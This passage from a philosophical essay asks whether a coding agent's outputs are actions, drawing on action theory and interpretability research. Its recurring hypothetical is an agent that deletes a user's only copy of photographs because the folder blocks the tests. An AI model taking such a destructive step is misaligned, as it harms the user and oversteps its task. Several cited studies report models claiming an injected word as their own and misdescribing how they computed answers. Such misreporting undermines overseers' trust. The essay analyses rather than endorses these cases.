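Mele replied that a desire can't be the agent because it doesn't deliberate or decide. On his view, someone who acts on a motive he disowns still takes part in what he does, though in a defective way. This seems right about the cutting remark, which is very unlike a knee reflex. Velleman was concerned with human action at its best. If a coding agent has nothing corresponding to a desire to act in accordance with reasons, that may make its planned deletion a poor example of action without making it a mere happening.

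### How both explanations can be true

In *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Dennett tried to explain why mechanical explanations seem to rule out explanations in terms of reasons. One of his examples is a man who never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects that he unconsciously hates his father, and a layman thinks he has made a bet. Then a surgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of the man's brain, and both have to give up their explanations. Dennett thought such examples mislead us because we usually look for a physical explanation when something has broken down, so we associate physical explanations with failures of reason and forget that they would also be available when everything is working.

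Dennett's example of a desk calculator shows how a mechanistic explanation and action can coexist. Asked whether the calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6, he works out the answer on paper and says yes. If he learns that a poor mathematician designed the machine, he has to study the blueprints instead, and if he learns that somebody has dropped it, he has to check the parts. Predictions based on the blueprints or parts assume neither that the calculator will get the answer right nor that it will get it wrong. Given its physical state, the calculator had to answer 108, and 108 is still the correct answer.

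Dennett also rejected the idea that if a person's behaviour was caused, nobody could have argued him out of it. An argument can change what a listener does because it sets off physical changes in his ears and brain. Dennett instead distinguished inputs that work as information from those that cause behaviour through what he called a short-circuit. If I creep up behind you and yell "Flinch, please!", you will flinch because of a short-circuit, not because I asked you to.

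We can draw the same distinction for a coding agent. Suppose a project note says that a folder contains the user's only copy of some photographs, and the agent leaves the folder alone. If the agent would also have heeded the warning in different words or another language, the note worked as information. A string of meaningless characters that happened to push the network towards a deletion command would be a short-circuit. Arithmetic explains the output in both cases, so we can't tell which occurred just from the fact that such an explanation exists.

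This reply leaves something out, as Davidson would point out. The calculator's answer was correct and physically inevitable, but its being correct may have had no part in producing it, just as the wish for cream soda had no part in the trip to the barber. (Dennett also accepted that a simple mechanical explanation does turn a piece of behaviour into a mere happening, so much depends on whether complexity makes a difference.)

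### Causes that make a difference

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the exclusion argument its best-known modern form. He argued that if a person's brain state is enough to cause a movement, then a mental state that depends on that brain state, but is not identical to it, can't also cause the movement. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009), reply that being enough for an effect is not the same as causing it.

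They borrow an example from Stephen Yablo. A trainer has taught a pigeon to peck at red things and nothing else. The pigeon sees a crimson target and pecks. The target's being crimson was enough to make it peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet one too. It was the redness that made the difference. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List states the idea as two conditions, which both have to be true if a mental state is the difference-making cause of an action:

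1. If the agent were not in that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent were in that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

List and Menzies apply this to experiments at Caltech in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded the activity of monkeys' neurons. A program used the neurons' average firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate, and so can encode the same intention. If the exact sequence had been slightly different, the monkey would still have had the same intention and reached for the same target. The exact sequence therefore fails the first condition, while the intention meets both.

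The same reasoning would apply to a language model that represented a folder as an obstacle and deleted it. Renaming a file or rewording the request would change thousands of activations, but the model might still represent the folder that way and delete it. The representation would then correspond to the red in the example and the exact activations to the crimson. Researchers can test whether a network has such a representation by altering its activations.

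A reason is not always the cause of the behaviour. If the trainer had rewarded only pecks at crimson, the target's redness would not be the cause, because the pigeon would ignore other reds. Similarly, if the model deletes the folder only when the request contains a particular phrase, and does something else when the user rewords it, the cause is the phrase. The folder being an obstacle is not the cause, because it is just as much of an obstacle under either wording. List and Menzies conclude that whether one level of explanation excludes another depends on the system. If they are right, step 2 of the sceptic's argument is not true in general, and one would have to examine outputs individually.

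Kim would answer that a cause must produce its effect, and that the exact activations alone produce the output. List and Menzies object that nobody has adequately explained what producing is. If producing an effect only means being sufficient for it, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill would cause him not to get pregnant. This is a good reason not to equate causing with being sufficient. But Kim could follow Anscombe, who treated production as a basic notion that needs no definition, and his disagreement with List and Menzies would remain.

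We can now apply the two conditions to the four deletion cases.

In the garbled-command case, the model's aim was to remove one temporary file. Without that aim, it would not have written the command and the folder would have survived, so the first condition holds. Whether the second holds depends on the fault. If the software cuts off every long path, the same aim would also have destroyed the folder in similar circumstances, so the aim is a difference-making cause of a deletion that nobody intended. If the fault was a one-off, the aim caused the command but not the deletion.

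The unlikely draw fails the second condition, because the same internal state would nearly always have led to a different command. The random number made the difference, since any number in a certain small range would have led to the deletion. List and Menzies deal only with deterministic causes. On another theory, the model's state might still count as a cause, as in Anscombe's example of the bomb and the Geiger counter, but it would be a weak one.

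In the inserted-command case, the model's states fail the first condition because the folder would have disappeared without them, while the intruder's intention meets both conditions.

The plan meets both conditions if the agent would have spared the folder had it not seen it as an obstacle, and would delete such folders in similar projects. But meeting both conditions is not enough for action. Davidson's climber would have held on without the thought of dropping the other man, and if he is a nervous person, the same thought would loosen his grip on other climbs too. His thought then meets both conditions, but he doesn't let go on purpose. Showing that a state makes a difference can answer the objection that reasons have no causal role, but it doesn't show whether the state caused the behavior in the way a reason does.

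### Alternatives at the level of agency

List thinks that choosing also requires real alternatives. This is a problem for a system that runs on a deterministic algorithm, because its complete state at any moment allows only one next step. He answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. When we describe it as an agent, we specify only its beliefs, goals and circumstances. Many exact states of the system are compatible with those, and they can lead to different actions.

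Suppose a coding agent has found that a folder blocks the tests but has not yet chosen a command. That description fits a huge number of exact states, which differ in details such as the wording of earlier messages. In some of these states the agent goes on to delete the folder, and in others it asks the user. Each exact state has only one outcome, but the agent's situation, described in terms of its beliefs and goals, leaves both open. List thinks this is the sense of "could have done otherwise" that matters for free will.

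This might seem only to redescribe our ignorance. A tossed coin's exact speed and spin determine how it lands. We call heads and tails both possible because we don't know those details, and nobody thinks the coin has a choice.

List has a partial answer. What anyone knows doesn't affect whether beliefs and goals of a certain kind are compatible with two outcomes. An engineer who had calculated the next command in advance could still agree that an agent with the same beliefs and goals might have issued another. List also thinks that choice requires more than alternatives. The coin has no goals, and in his view even a simple chess computer doesn't choose, because we can explain it well without treating it as choosing.

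List suggests attributing choice to a machine if it is so complex that explaining it any other way is practically infeasible. Whether a machine qualifies then depends on who is explaining it, because what is feasible varies from one explainer to another. His answer also won't satisfy people who think a real choice requires that the same agent, in exactly the same state, have more than one possible future.

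But action may not need alternatives of either kind. Martin Luther reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church. Dennett took him at his word and still regarded the refusal as Luther's own free act. List thinks Luther could have given in but was unwilling to abandon his values. Neither doubts that Luther acted. The two conditions for difference-making don't require an open future either, since they compare the actual situation with ones in which the agent's state or surroundings differ.

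### Drawing a token

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), the engineer Joseph Keshet argues that sampling doesn't give a language model the open future that a deterministic system lacks. When the software draws a token from a probability distribution, the model doesn't deliberate, weigh the alternatives or commit to one of them. Randomness, he writes, brings "indeterminacy, not authorship". He says the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and keep the most common answer, because counting answers is not the same as endorsing one.

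Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility. He holds that a responsible agent must recognise its actions as its own and be able to answer for them. A cat presumably can't do this either, so a language model that fails his test might still have minimal agency.

A random step doesn't prevent a system from choosing, even though drawing a token is not in itself a choice. We can see this from human brains. In one experiment, Benjamin Libet asked people to make a simple movement whenever they felt the urge. Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2012) proposed that random fluctuations in neural activity determine the timing of such a movement when the person has no reason to prefer one moment to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their model has passed its tests. If it is correct, chance explains why a participant moved her hand at one moment and not a second later, but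 she still moved it intentionally, because she was following the instructions.

Keshet could say that the participant understands the instructions and has agreed to follow them, and that neither is true of a language model. But then the model's lack of understanding rules out choice, and the sampling is irrelevant.

Noise matters less when it settles something that the model's other states left open. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two equally good names for a new file, the random draw between them is like the timing of the participant's movement. In the unlikely draw, the model's states strongly favoured sparing the folder and chance overrode them, which is more like a muscle twitch that spoils a movement.

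Removing the randomness wouldn't make much difference to Keshet's argument. He lists greedy decoding among the sampling methods, although it involves no chance because the software always takes the most probable token. He would also deny that greedy outputs are choices, so randomness can't be what disqualifies the others. It would be strange, too, if an operator could turn mere happenings into actions by changing a setting. Ordinary sampling usually uses numbers that a deterministic formula generates from a starting value, so anyone who reuses that value can reproduce the output. It is hard to believe that the deletion would have been more or less of an action if the number had come from radioactive decay.

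Greedy decoding does change how closely the output depends on the model's internal states. Suppose the model has only two commands, and representing the folder as an obstacle raises the probability of deletion from 0.05 to 0.55. With sampling, the agent deletes the folder in about 55 of 100 runs when it has that representation and in about 5 of 100 when it doesn't. With greedy decoding, it deletes the folder in all 100 runs with the representation and in none without it. The representation now meets List's two conditions perfectly, although nothing inside the network has changed. The unlikely draw can't happen with greedy decoding, because the software never picks a command with a probability of 0.001 over a much more probable one.

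A sceptic who argues that neither a random output nor a determined one can be an action, because the first is an accident and the second is mere mechanism, would have to say the same of every human movement. Keshet doesn't rely on this argument, and accepts that people can be free in a deterministic world if they respond to reasons and regard their actions as their own.

His case therefore rests mainly on a distinction he takes from the philosopher John Searle. A person's thought that there is a dog in the yard has original, or intrinsic, intentionality, meaning it is about the dog whether or not anyone interprets it. A thermometer reading of 22°C has only derived intentionality, because it is about the temperature only insofar as people use it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Searle argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is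 never enough to give the symbols meaning for the person or machine following them. Keshet thinks a language model is in this position, because it learned statistical relations between words without any contact with the things they stand for. If its states are about nothing, none of them is a belief about the folder, and the planned deletion fails Davidson's test for action.

This objection is much stronger than the one about sampling, but Keshet's account of training doesn't fit a coding agent very well. He describes models that learn only to predict existing text and sample only after training, which leaves out reinforcement learning. When a model trained with reinforcement learning learns to treat an error message as a sign that a file is missing, the missing file helps explain why it learned this. On Dretske's theory, a state with that kind of history represents the file without needing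 an interpreter, unlike a thermometer reading.

Searle would not have accepted this, because the error message reaches the model only as more symbols. But a brain receives only nerve impulses, and its states are still about dogs and yards. Searle attributed this to the causal powers of living brains, and said that even a perfect simulation of a brain would lack them. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to deny that language models have beliefs, but that reason is a claim about what brains have and computers lack. It doesn't follow from the fact that arithmetic explains the output.

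## Whether complexity turns events into actions

Engineers can describe both a thermostat and a language model without mentioning reasons. Yet few people think a thermostat acts, and many are less sure about the model. The obvious difference is that the model is far more complex. Dennett accepted that what a simple enough mechanism produces is a mere happening, which suggests that a complex enough one might produce actions.

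"Complex" can mean that a mechanism is too large for people to follow, that a system's behaviour has no short description that leaves out its goals, or that a mechanism's parts jointly drive what it does, rather than just passing on outside input.

### Mechanisms too large to follow

List denies that a chess computer chooses its moves, even though it seems to pursue a goal when it scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. He argues that a fixed rule that takes the computer from each position to the next explains its moves just as well as a goal does. He would change this judgment only if explaining the system without goals were infeasible in practice.

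List notes that if the chess computer's fixed rule is "play the move with the highest score", the goal may still be there under another name. To leave it out, one would have to specify a move for every position, and chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions. By the standard of infeasibility, the chess computer might then be making choices. A programmer could reply that the scores are only numbers and need not be called a goal, but the same is true of everything inside a language model.

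Complexity is not enough to turn events into actions. Nobody can track all the air in a storm, and storms don't act. If complexity were enough, whether a system is an agent would also depend on the progress of research. Suppose researchers learned to explain a coding agent's commands in a page about its activations, without mentioning beliefs or goals. If the system had been an agent because it was too complex to explain this way, it would stop being one when they published the page, although nothing in the system had changed.

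List also gives a stricter standard, that we should attribute choice only when doing so is "explanatorily clearly superior". A storm doesn't meet it, because saying that a storm wants to reach the coast doesn't help anyone forecast it, however hard the physics is. People once explained thunder by the anger of the gods because they had no better explanation, but it was still a poor one.

The stricter standard also helps answer the objection about research. List treats a good explanation as evidence of agency, so he could say that the researchers had weakened the evidence without changing the system. Their page might also be a feasible explanation but not as good a one. It might cover the projects they studied but not predict what the agent would do if someone disabled its usual command. Or it might describe one state that registers failing tests and a process that selects commands likely to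 make them pass, and so explain how the agent pursues its goal.

How hard a system is to follow depends partly on the people trying to follow it. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, calls a network "inference-opaque" if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. To find the source of this opacity, Søgaard takes an easily understood model, such as a short series of if-then questions, and considers what happens when it gains one of the typical features of neural networks. Size makes the model opaque, but continuous numbers, nonlinear steps and internal variables with no fixed meaning don't. No one could follow a series of a million nested questions, even if each question were as simple as before.

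A series of questions might sort parcels by postcode. The number of questions is a real property of the sorting system, but whether there are too many to keep track of depends on human memory. It is hard to see how adding questions until we lose track could turn the sorting into an action.

People are opaque too. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She diagnoses sleep apnoea in Eric, who has bushy eyebrows and breathes badly at night. Mary may not know whether the eyebrows influenced her. A brain scanner might one day show that she made the diagnosis for a bad reason, but she would still have made it.

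### Descriptions that need goals

The length of a description seems to depend less on the observer. Mathematicians define the complexity of a record as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. That length varies with the programming language, but by no more than the size of a translator that lets one language run programs written in the other. The translator stays the same size however long the record is, so the choice of language hardly matters for a long record.

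High complexity, measured by the length of the shortest description, is not a sign of agency. A record of 10,000 coin tosses scores high because it can hardly be described more briefly than by listing every toss. A more relevant measure could be the difference in length between the shortest description that uses goals and the shortest one that doesn't. This applies the idea behind Dennett's real patterns to goals.

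That difference is hard to establish. Researchers can prove that a record has a short description by producing one, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none, because no general method can find the shortest program for every record. A huge number of weights doesn't prove it either. As Søgaard points out, a much smaller model can often reproduce most of what a very large one does, although summaries usually become less faithful as they get shorter.

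The answer can also depend on how much behaviour we include. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among eight commands. We could describe it as picking whichever command is most likely to get the tests passing, which takes 200 bits to state and is wrong 10% of the time. Or we could list 40 rules, such as "after a missing-file error, create the file", which together take 1,200 bits and are wrong 2% of the time. The table shows the total length of each description, including the bits needed to correct its errors.

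| Choices recorded | Description using a goal | Description using rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 bits | 1,398 bits |
| 10,000 | 7,697 bits | 3,176 bits |

The goal is the better description of the shorter record because it is quick to state, but the rules describe the longer record better because they are more accurate. If the next choices came from unfamiliar projects, the rules might fail and the goal might again be the better description. One could avoid choosing a record by including everything the agent would do in any circumstances. What the agent would do is a fact about it, though nobody could write it all down.

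We also need a standard for which descriptions use goals. A reasonable one is that a description uses a goal if it predicts each output by ranking the possible results and picking the best. Once we fix that standard and the range of behaviour, whether goals give the shortest description no longer depends on the observer. But List's chess computer may then pass this test easily, since a short program that ranks moves predicts everything it does, so passing doesn't depend on complexity as such.

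### Behaviour with no shortcut

Some processes may be impossible to predict without going through them step by step. Stephen Wolfram calls such processes computationally irreducible and suggests that this is why human will appears to be free. Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can appear free without being free. In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, Krumm and Müller (2021) accept that distinction and look for a property relevant to actual freedom.

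Krumm and Müller imagine a man, John Smith, who chooses each morning among thousands of possible breakfasts. One day he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The night before, scientists scanned his flat and his brain, and a computer locked in a safe uses the scan to calculate what he will cook. Krumm and Müller argue that his freedom depends on whether the computer could get the right answer without containing anything that corresponds to his memory of his wife, not on whether it finishes before or after breakfast. If it couldn't, every successful prediction includes a copy of the thoughts that led to the omelette, and we can regard John as the source of his decision. They call this computational sourcehood and conjecture, but do not prove, that many kinds of processes have it.

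This kind of complexity would be a property of the process, regardless of how clever the observer was. But the more widespread it is, the less it helps distinguish actions from other events. A storm, for example, might be the source of its rain in the same sense. The example of John's cooking takes for granted that his memory contributed to it, and that contribution is part of what makes the cooking an action.

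Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, goes further and treats unpredictability as part of autonomy. Azadi argues that a system able to pursue arbitrary goals could carry out any computation. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary computation will ever finish, so none could answer every question about the system's future. But an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also carry out any computation, and Azadi denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, so even on this view unpredictability isn't enough for agency. It doesn't seem necessary either. List's friends know that he dislikes alcohol and can predict that he won't order it in a restaurant, but he still chooses his drink.

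### Causes inside the system

A system can also be complex in how its parts contribute to what it does. In *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), Juel, Comolatti and colleagues tried to measure how much a simulated agent's internal states and its sensors each contribute to its movements.

Their measure works backwards from an event to the earlier state it most strongly indicates. Suppose a switch turns on only if both its inputs are on, and all four combinations of inputs are equally likely. If the switch is on, the probability that both inputs were on rises from 1/4 to 1. The strength of the cause is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities, log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the switch is off, the probability that a given input was off rises only from 1/2 to 2/3, so the strength of that cause is log₂ (4/3), or about 0.415 bits. When an event has several parts, the measure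 counts only what they indicate together beyond what they indicate separately.

Juel and colleagues then traced the causes of those causes, stopping after 15 steps or when only sensors remained. They calculated how much of the total causal strength came from the sensors and how much from the internal elements. The larger the internal share, the more the movement was "caused from within".

The agents had to move left or right to catch falling blocks of some widths and avoid blocks of others. Each had a network of at most eight on/off elements: two sensors, two motors and four internal elements. In the easiest condition, agents had to catch blocks of width 1 and avoid blocks of width 3. A second group had the same task but only one sensor. A third had both sensors but had to catch widths 1 and 4 and avoid widths 2 and 3. For each condition, Juel and colleagues ran 50 simulations of evolution,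 each lasting 30,000 generations.

In both harder conditions, the chains of causes lasted longer inside the agents. But only the one-sensor agents had a larger internal share than agents in the easiest condition, apparently because they used memory to make up for the missing sensor. That result comes from the 11 of 50 runs in which one-sensor agents reached an 80% success rate.

This measure has the advantage of applying to individual movements. In one example, an agent moved right twice. One of its sensors was connected to both motors each time but helped to cause only the second movement. The measure could therefore separate the plan from the inserted command in the deletion cases, because the command had no cause inside the model.

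An event's internal share doesn't determine whether it is an action, however. A wind-up clock needs almost nothing from outside to turn its hands, and the climber's own thought loosens his grip, but neither event is an action. A goalkeeper's dive is an action, even though she responds from moment to moment to what she sees.

In *A macro agent and its actions* (2020), Albantakis, Massari and colleagues examined a similar agent made of 72 logic gates, which they also described as seven larger elements. To move left, it turned one motor on and kept the other off. At the level of the gates, each motor's state had its own cause, but the combination had none, because the gates that controlled the two motors shared no inputs. At the level of the larger elements, the combination had its own cause, with a strength of 0.35 bits. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the gates are enough to predict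 the movement but not to explain why it happened. A critic could reply that once we know why each motor was on or off, there is nothing left to explain.

This would be very hard to do for a large network, because the analysis has to consider groups of elements as well as single ones. Eight elements form 255 groups, and 43 form almost 9 trillion. Albantakis and colleagues studied 43 of their gates in detail, but their software could not fully calculate how integrated those gates were, so they used shortcuts that the simple wiring allowed. A language model has far more activations, and they take continuous values. Researchers would have to combine them into a manageable number of elements and work out how these behave in every combination of states, including combinations that never occur in use.

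They would also have to decide what counts as outside. A coding agent may keep its plan in text it wrote earlier, which comes back to the network as input. If that text counts as outside, even a carefully planned deletion will seem to come largely from outside.

None of these studies comes near that scale. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applied a related analysis to the yeast cell cycle, but it too used a model whose elements are either on or off. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) describes a statistical alternative that works from a record of behaviour. It counts a system as autonomous if the system's past helps to predict its future beyond what outside variables predict. But a storm would probably pass this test, since the wind and pressure inside it today help to predict what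 it will do tomorrow.

### Several dimensions and no threshold

If no single measure marks where agency begins, one option is to stop looking for that point. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook collects properties that different disciplines associate with agency and reduces them to eight dimensions. A system's ratings on all eight make up its agential profile. The table gives Crook's rough ratings for a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning to keep people watching.

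| Dimension | Meaning | Video recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about certain results in varied contexts | High |
| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High |
| Learning | Changing with experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Adjusting to the context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without a prompt | Low to moderate |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
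| Reflexivity | Reflecting on one's own goals and reasons | Very low |
| Embodiment | Having a body in an environment | Very low |

Crook thinks some goal-directedness may be necessary for agency, but he doesn't try to settle whether the recommender is an agent. He is concerned that people recognise agents mainly by features such as a body and self-started movement, and so may not be on their guard against a recommender whose goal conflicts with theirs.

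Complexity is not one of the eight dimensions, although a system may need a complex mechanism to rate highly on some of them. Many disagreements about AI agency concern which dimensions matter. Dretske's theory makes learning essential, while those who tie agency to staying alive emphasise embodiment. Averaging the ratings would hide these disagreements. There may be no definite answer to whether some systems are agents, just as there may be none to whether a weightlifter who can't run a mile is fit. Even then, not every output would be a borderline case, since the inserted command, for example, didn't come from the coding agent at all.

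Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, asks whether the step from non-agent to agent is simply a matter of complexity. His example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. It is clearly doing something as it moves around the floor, but nobody thinks it is complex enough to be an agent as people are. Suppose an engineer gives it a program that simulates the weather but has no effect on its wheels. The robot is now much more complex but no closer to acting. A far smaller program that lets it find another way to a dirty corner when a chair blocks its path would bring it closer.

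## What interpretability can show about why an output occurred

A system can contain information that has no effect on what it does. A vacuum cleaner could simulate the weather, for example, without the simulation affecting how it moves. To learn whether something inside a system explains its behavior, we have to find out what that part contributes to the output. Interpretability researchers do this for neural networks by identifying internal states, altering them and seeing how the output changes.

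Suppose such researchers wanted to show that the coding agent deleted a folder intentionally. Their evidence would have to support four claims:

1. Before the agent wrote the command, one of its internal states represented a goal or an effect that the command would have.
2. Changing that state changes the command in the way the state's content predicts. An agent that stops representing the folder as an obstacle should leave it alone, not write gibberish.
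3. If something disturbs the agent on the way to its goal, it corrects its course.
4. The state leads to the command by a route on which its content matters, unlike the thought that loosens the climber's grip.

Davidson would require a represented goal that causes the command, and Frankfurt would require the ability to correct course. Together, these requirements test for intentional action. The spider in Frankfurt's example acts but would fail the test because it has no intentions, so an output that failed might still show minimal agency.

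### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest tool is a probe, a small program that predicts a fact from a network's activations. Researchers collect activations from many inputs, train the probe to predict, for example, whether the input mentions a missing file, and then test it on new inputs. If it predicts accurately, the activations carry that information.

Two other tools change the activations. In steering, researchers add a pattern associated with some concept. For example, they can get a pattern for capital letters by recording the activations on a text in capitals and subtracting those on an ordinary text. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the output shifts towards that of the run they copied from, the copied activations affected the output.

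Researchers need these tools because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) imagine a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the later numbers from the model's activations, even though the model plans nothing. A flexible probe can also memorise the right answers while it is being trained, in which case its success shows little about the network.

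*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something and so to drive appropriate behaviour. It also distinguishes the component from its content, since researchers use the word "feature" for both. Researchers can find the component without knowing what it represents. For example, a state that is active when the coding agent reads about the folder might represent the folder as an obstacle to the tests, or only as something that an error message mentioned. Researchers could start to distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the state is also active when the agent reads error messages that mention harmless folders.

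The number of states to find may also be unclear. Tools that divide activations into features produce finer or coarser features depending on the settings researchers choose. One setting might give a single feature for obstacles, while another might give separate features for locked files and outdated files. Williams and colleagues see no need for a single correct division and would judge each by how well it helps researchers understand causes and predict and change outputs.

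### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, writes couplets. They trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. They used this network to trace which features contributed to a given word, then checked the results by altering those features in the original model.

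Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that the model, though it writes one token at a time, had selected possible last words before it started the second line. Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it", the line ended in "jaguar".

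The researchers also added features for words the model had not planned. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in the added word 70% of the time. The earlier words could change too, as when "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, the "rabbit" feature also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. This resembles the order of means and ends in Anscombe's example of the man at the pump, because the model writes "like a starving" on the way to "rabbit".

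So there is evidence that a state in the model represents a coming word, and that changing this state changes the output as its content predicts. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Some altered lines also made little sense. For example, a poem about a bot named Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", which ends with the added word, "green", although nothing earlier in the line leads up to it.

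The features are not specific to planning. The "green" feature is active wherever the word "green" appears, even misspelled. Likewise, a shopper's list and a detective's list can contain the same words, and one is the shopper's because of how she uses it. If "rabbit" is a plan at the line break, it is because of what the feature does there. Finding "rabbit" in the activations with a probe doesn't show whether it is a plan or a record of something the model has just read.

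Hanna and Ameisen define planning by its effects. An internal state must cause the model both to produce a certain later word, which they call forward planning, and to write something beforehand that fits that word, which they call backward planning. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a". The largest model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases where it was correct, and the smallest two always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help.

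Couplets gave a different result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen could switch it to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the lines it wrote after the switch led up to the new rhyme no better than its original lines did. It seemed to write most of the line without a particular ending selected, and to retrieve the sound it had to match only near the end. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses a similar test, deleting the last word of a finished line and having the model supply it again. If the model wrote the line to lead up to "trick", it should choose a word with that rhyme more often than it does after other lines.

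A model that fails such a test may still be doing something on purpose. A person who improvises a rhyme at the last moment rhymes intentionally, and someone can intentionally answer "yes" to a question without saying anything earlier to prepare for it. Backward planning is strong evidence that a system is using means to an end, but an action can be too short to require it.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, provide the clearest case of information that a model contains but does not use. They studied three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this changed the ending to the new rhyme in up to 63% of completions, an estimate based on only five pairs of poems,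 with a plausible range of 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, because those models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui suggest that the activations at the line break may pick up information about that word incidentally, without any later computation using it.

An intervention can mislead too. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to extend the Claude result to four models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights. In one set of 720 lines, adding a word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the next line 703 times, but the rhyme at the end stayed the same. The model produced the word immediately instead of building the line towards it. A researcher who checked only whether the word appeared in the line would have counted this as a success. This is a simple example of a deviant route,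 in which the state's content appears in the output without having worked as a plan. Replacing all the activations at the line break changed the rhyme in just 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

Jacopin treats this as limiting the earlier finding, not refuting it. The experiments show that some language models plan a rhyme a line ahead and others, especially small ones, do not. Coding agents now run on much more capable models than any of these. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so it is probably more common in today's agents, but results about couplets can't establish that an agent planned a particular command.

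### Asking a model whether it meant it

Researchers can also ask a model whether it meant to produce an output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gave Claude models a sentence and told them to say the first word that came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models usually called it an accident. In other trials, he also added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 was then more likely to claim the word as its own, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

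Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words. Adding the pattern for the inserted word reduced the disavowals more than adding the pattern for an unrelated word, so interference alone can't explain the effect. Adding the pattern afterwards, while the model was reading the question about its reply, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore seems to depend on the network's activity before the word appeared.

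This experiment tests self-report, not action. Lindsey put "bread" into the reply in both kinds of trial, so the model never produced the word itself, and it is wrong when it says that it meant to. The experiment shows that such an answer can depend on more than the visible text, which bears on Anscombe's claim that agents know what they are doing without observing it. A model that could only reread its own reply would be like the detective following the shopper. Opus 4.1 is more like a shopper who finds bread in her basket and tries to remember whether she wanted any. But remembering afterward is still not the knowledge Anscombe had in mind, which an agent has while acting.

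A model's explanation of its output may not match how it produced that output. Lindsey and colleagues found such a mismatch when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, but one set of its features had estimated that the sum was near 92 while another worked out that it ended in 5. People don't know how their brains add either, and the model was right that it was adding, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that it failed Anscombe's requirement that agents know what they are doing.

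*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports a related effect in Llama-3.1-70B, which other researchers can download. The study used eight pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt asked the model to think of a food and the second asked it to describe haggis. When the prompt left the topic open, the model tended to settle on one before writing its first token. The researchers could make it begin with "Haggis is" instead, then have it judge whether someone else had written that opening.

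The model's verdict on whether its answer had been interfered with depended on a stored record of the topic. The researchers let the model answer the open question freely, then replaced its stored activations for the question with those from the haggis prompt. With the right timing, the model wrongly reported interference in all eight subjects. The researchers also did the reverse in five subjects where the model normally detected a planted beginning, with probabilities from 0.56 to 0.99. When they made the stored topic match the planted words, the probability of detection fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. The replacement worked even after the model had finished answering, so the model apparently compares its answer with the stored topic only when it has to give a verdict.

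The model also reacted without being asked, becoming less certain about its later tokens after a beginning that didn't fit its topic. This is a response to a disturbance, but not yet guidance. A driver who hits a patch of ice may grip the wheel harder without steering back into her lane. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the model's uncertainty, not whether it returned to the topic it had chosen.

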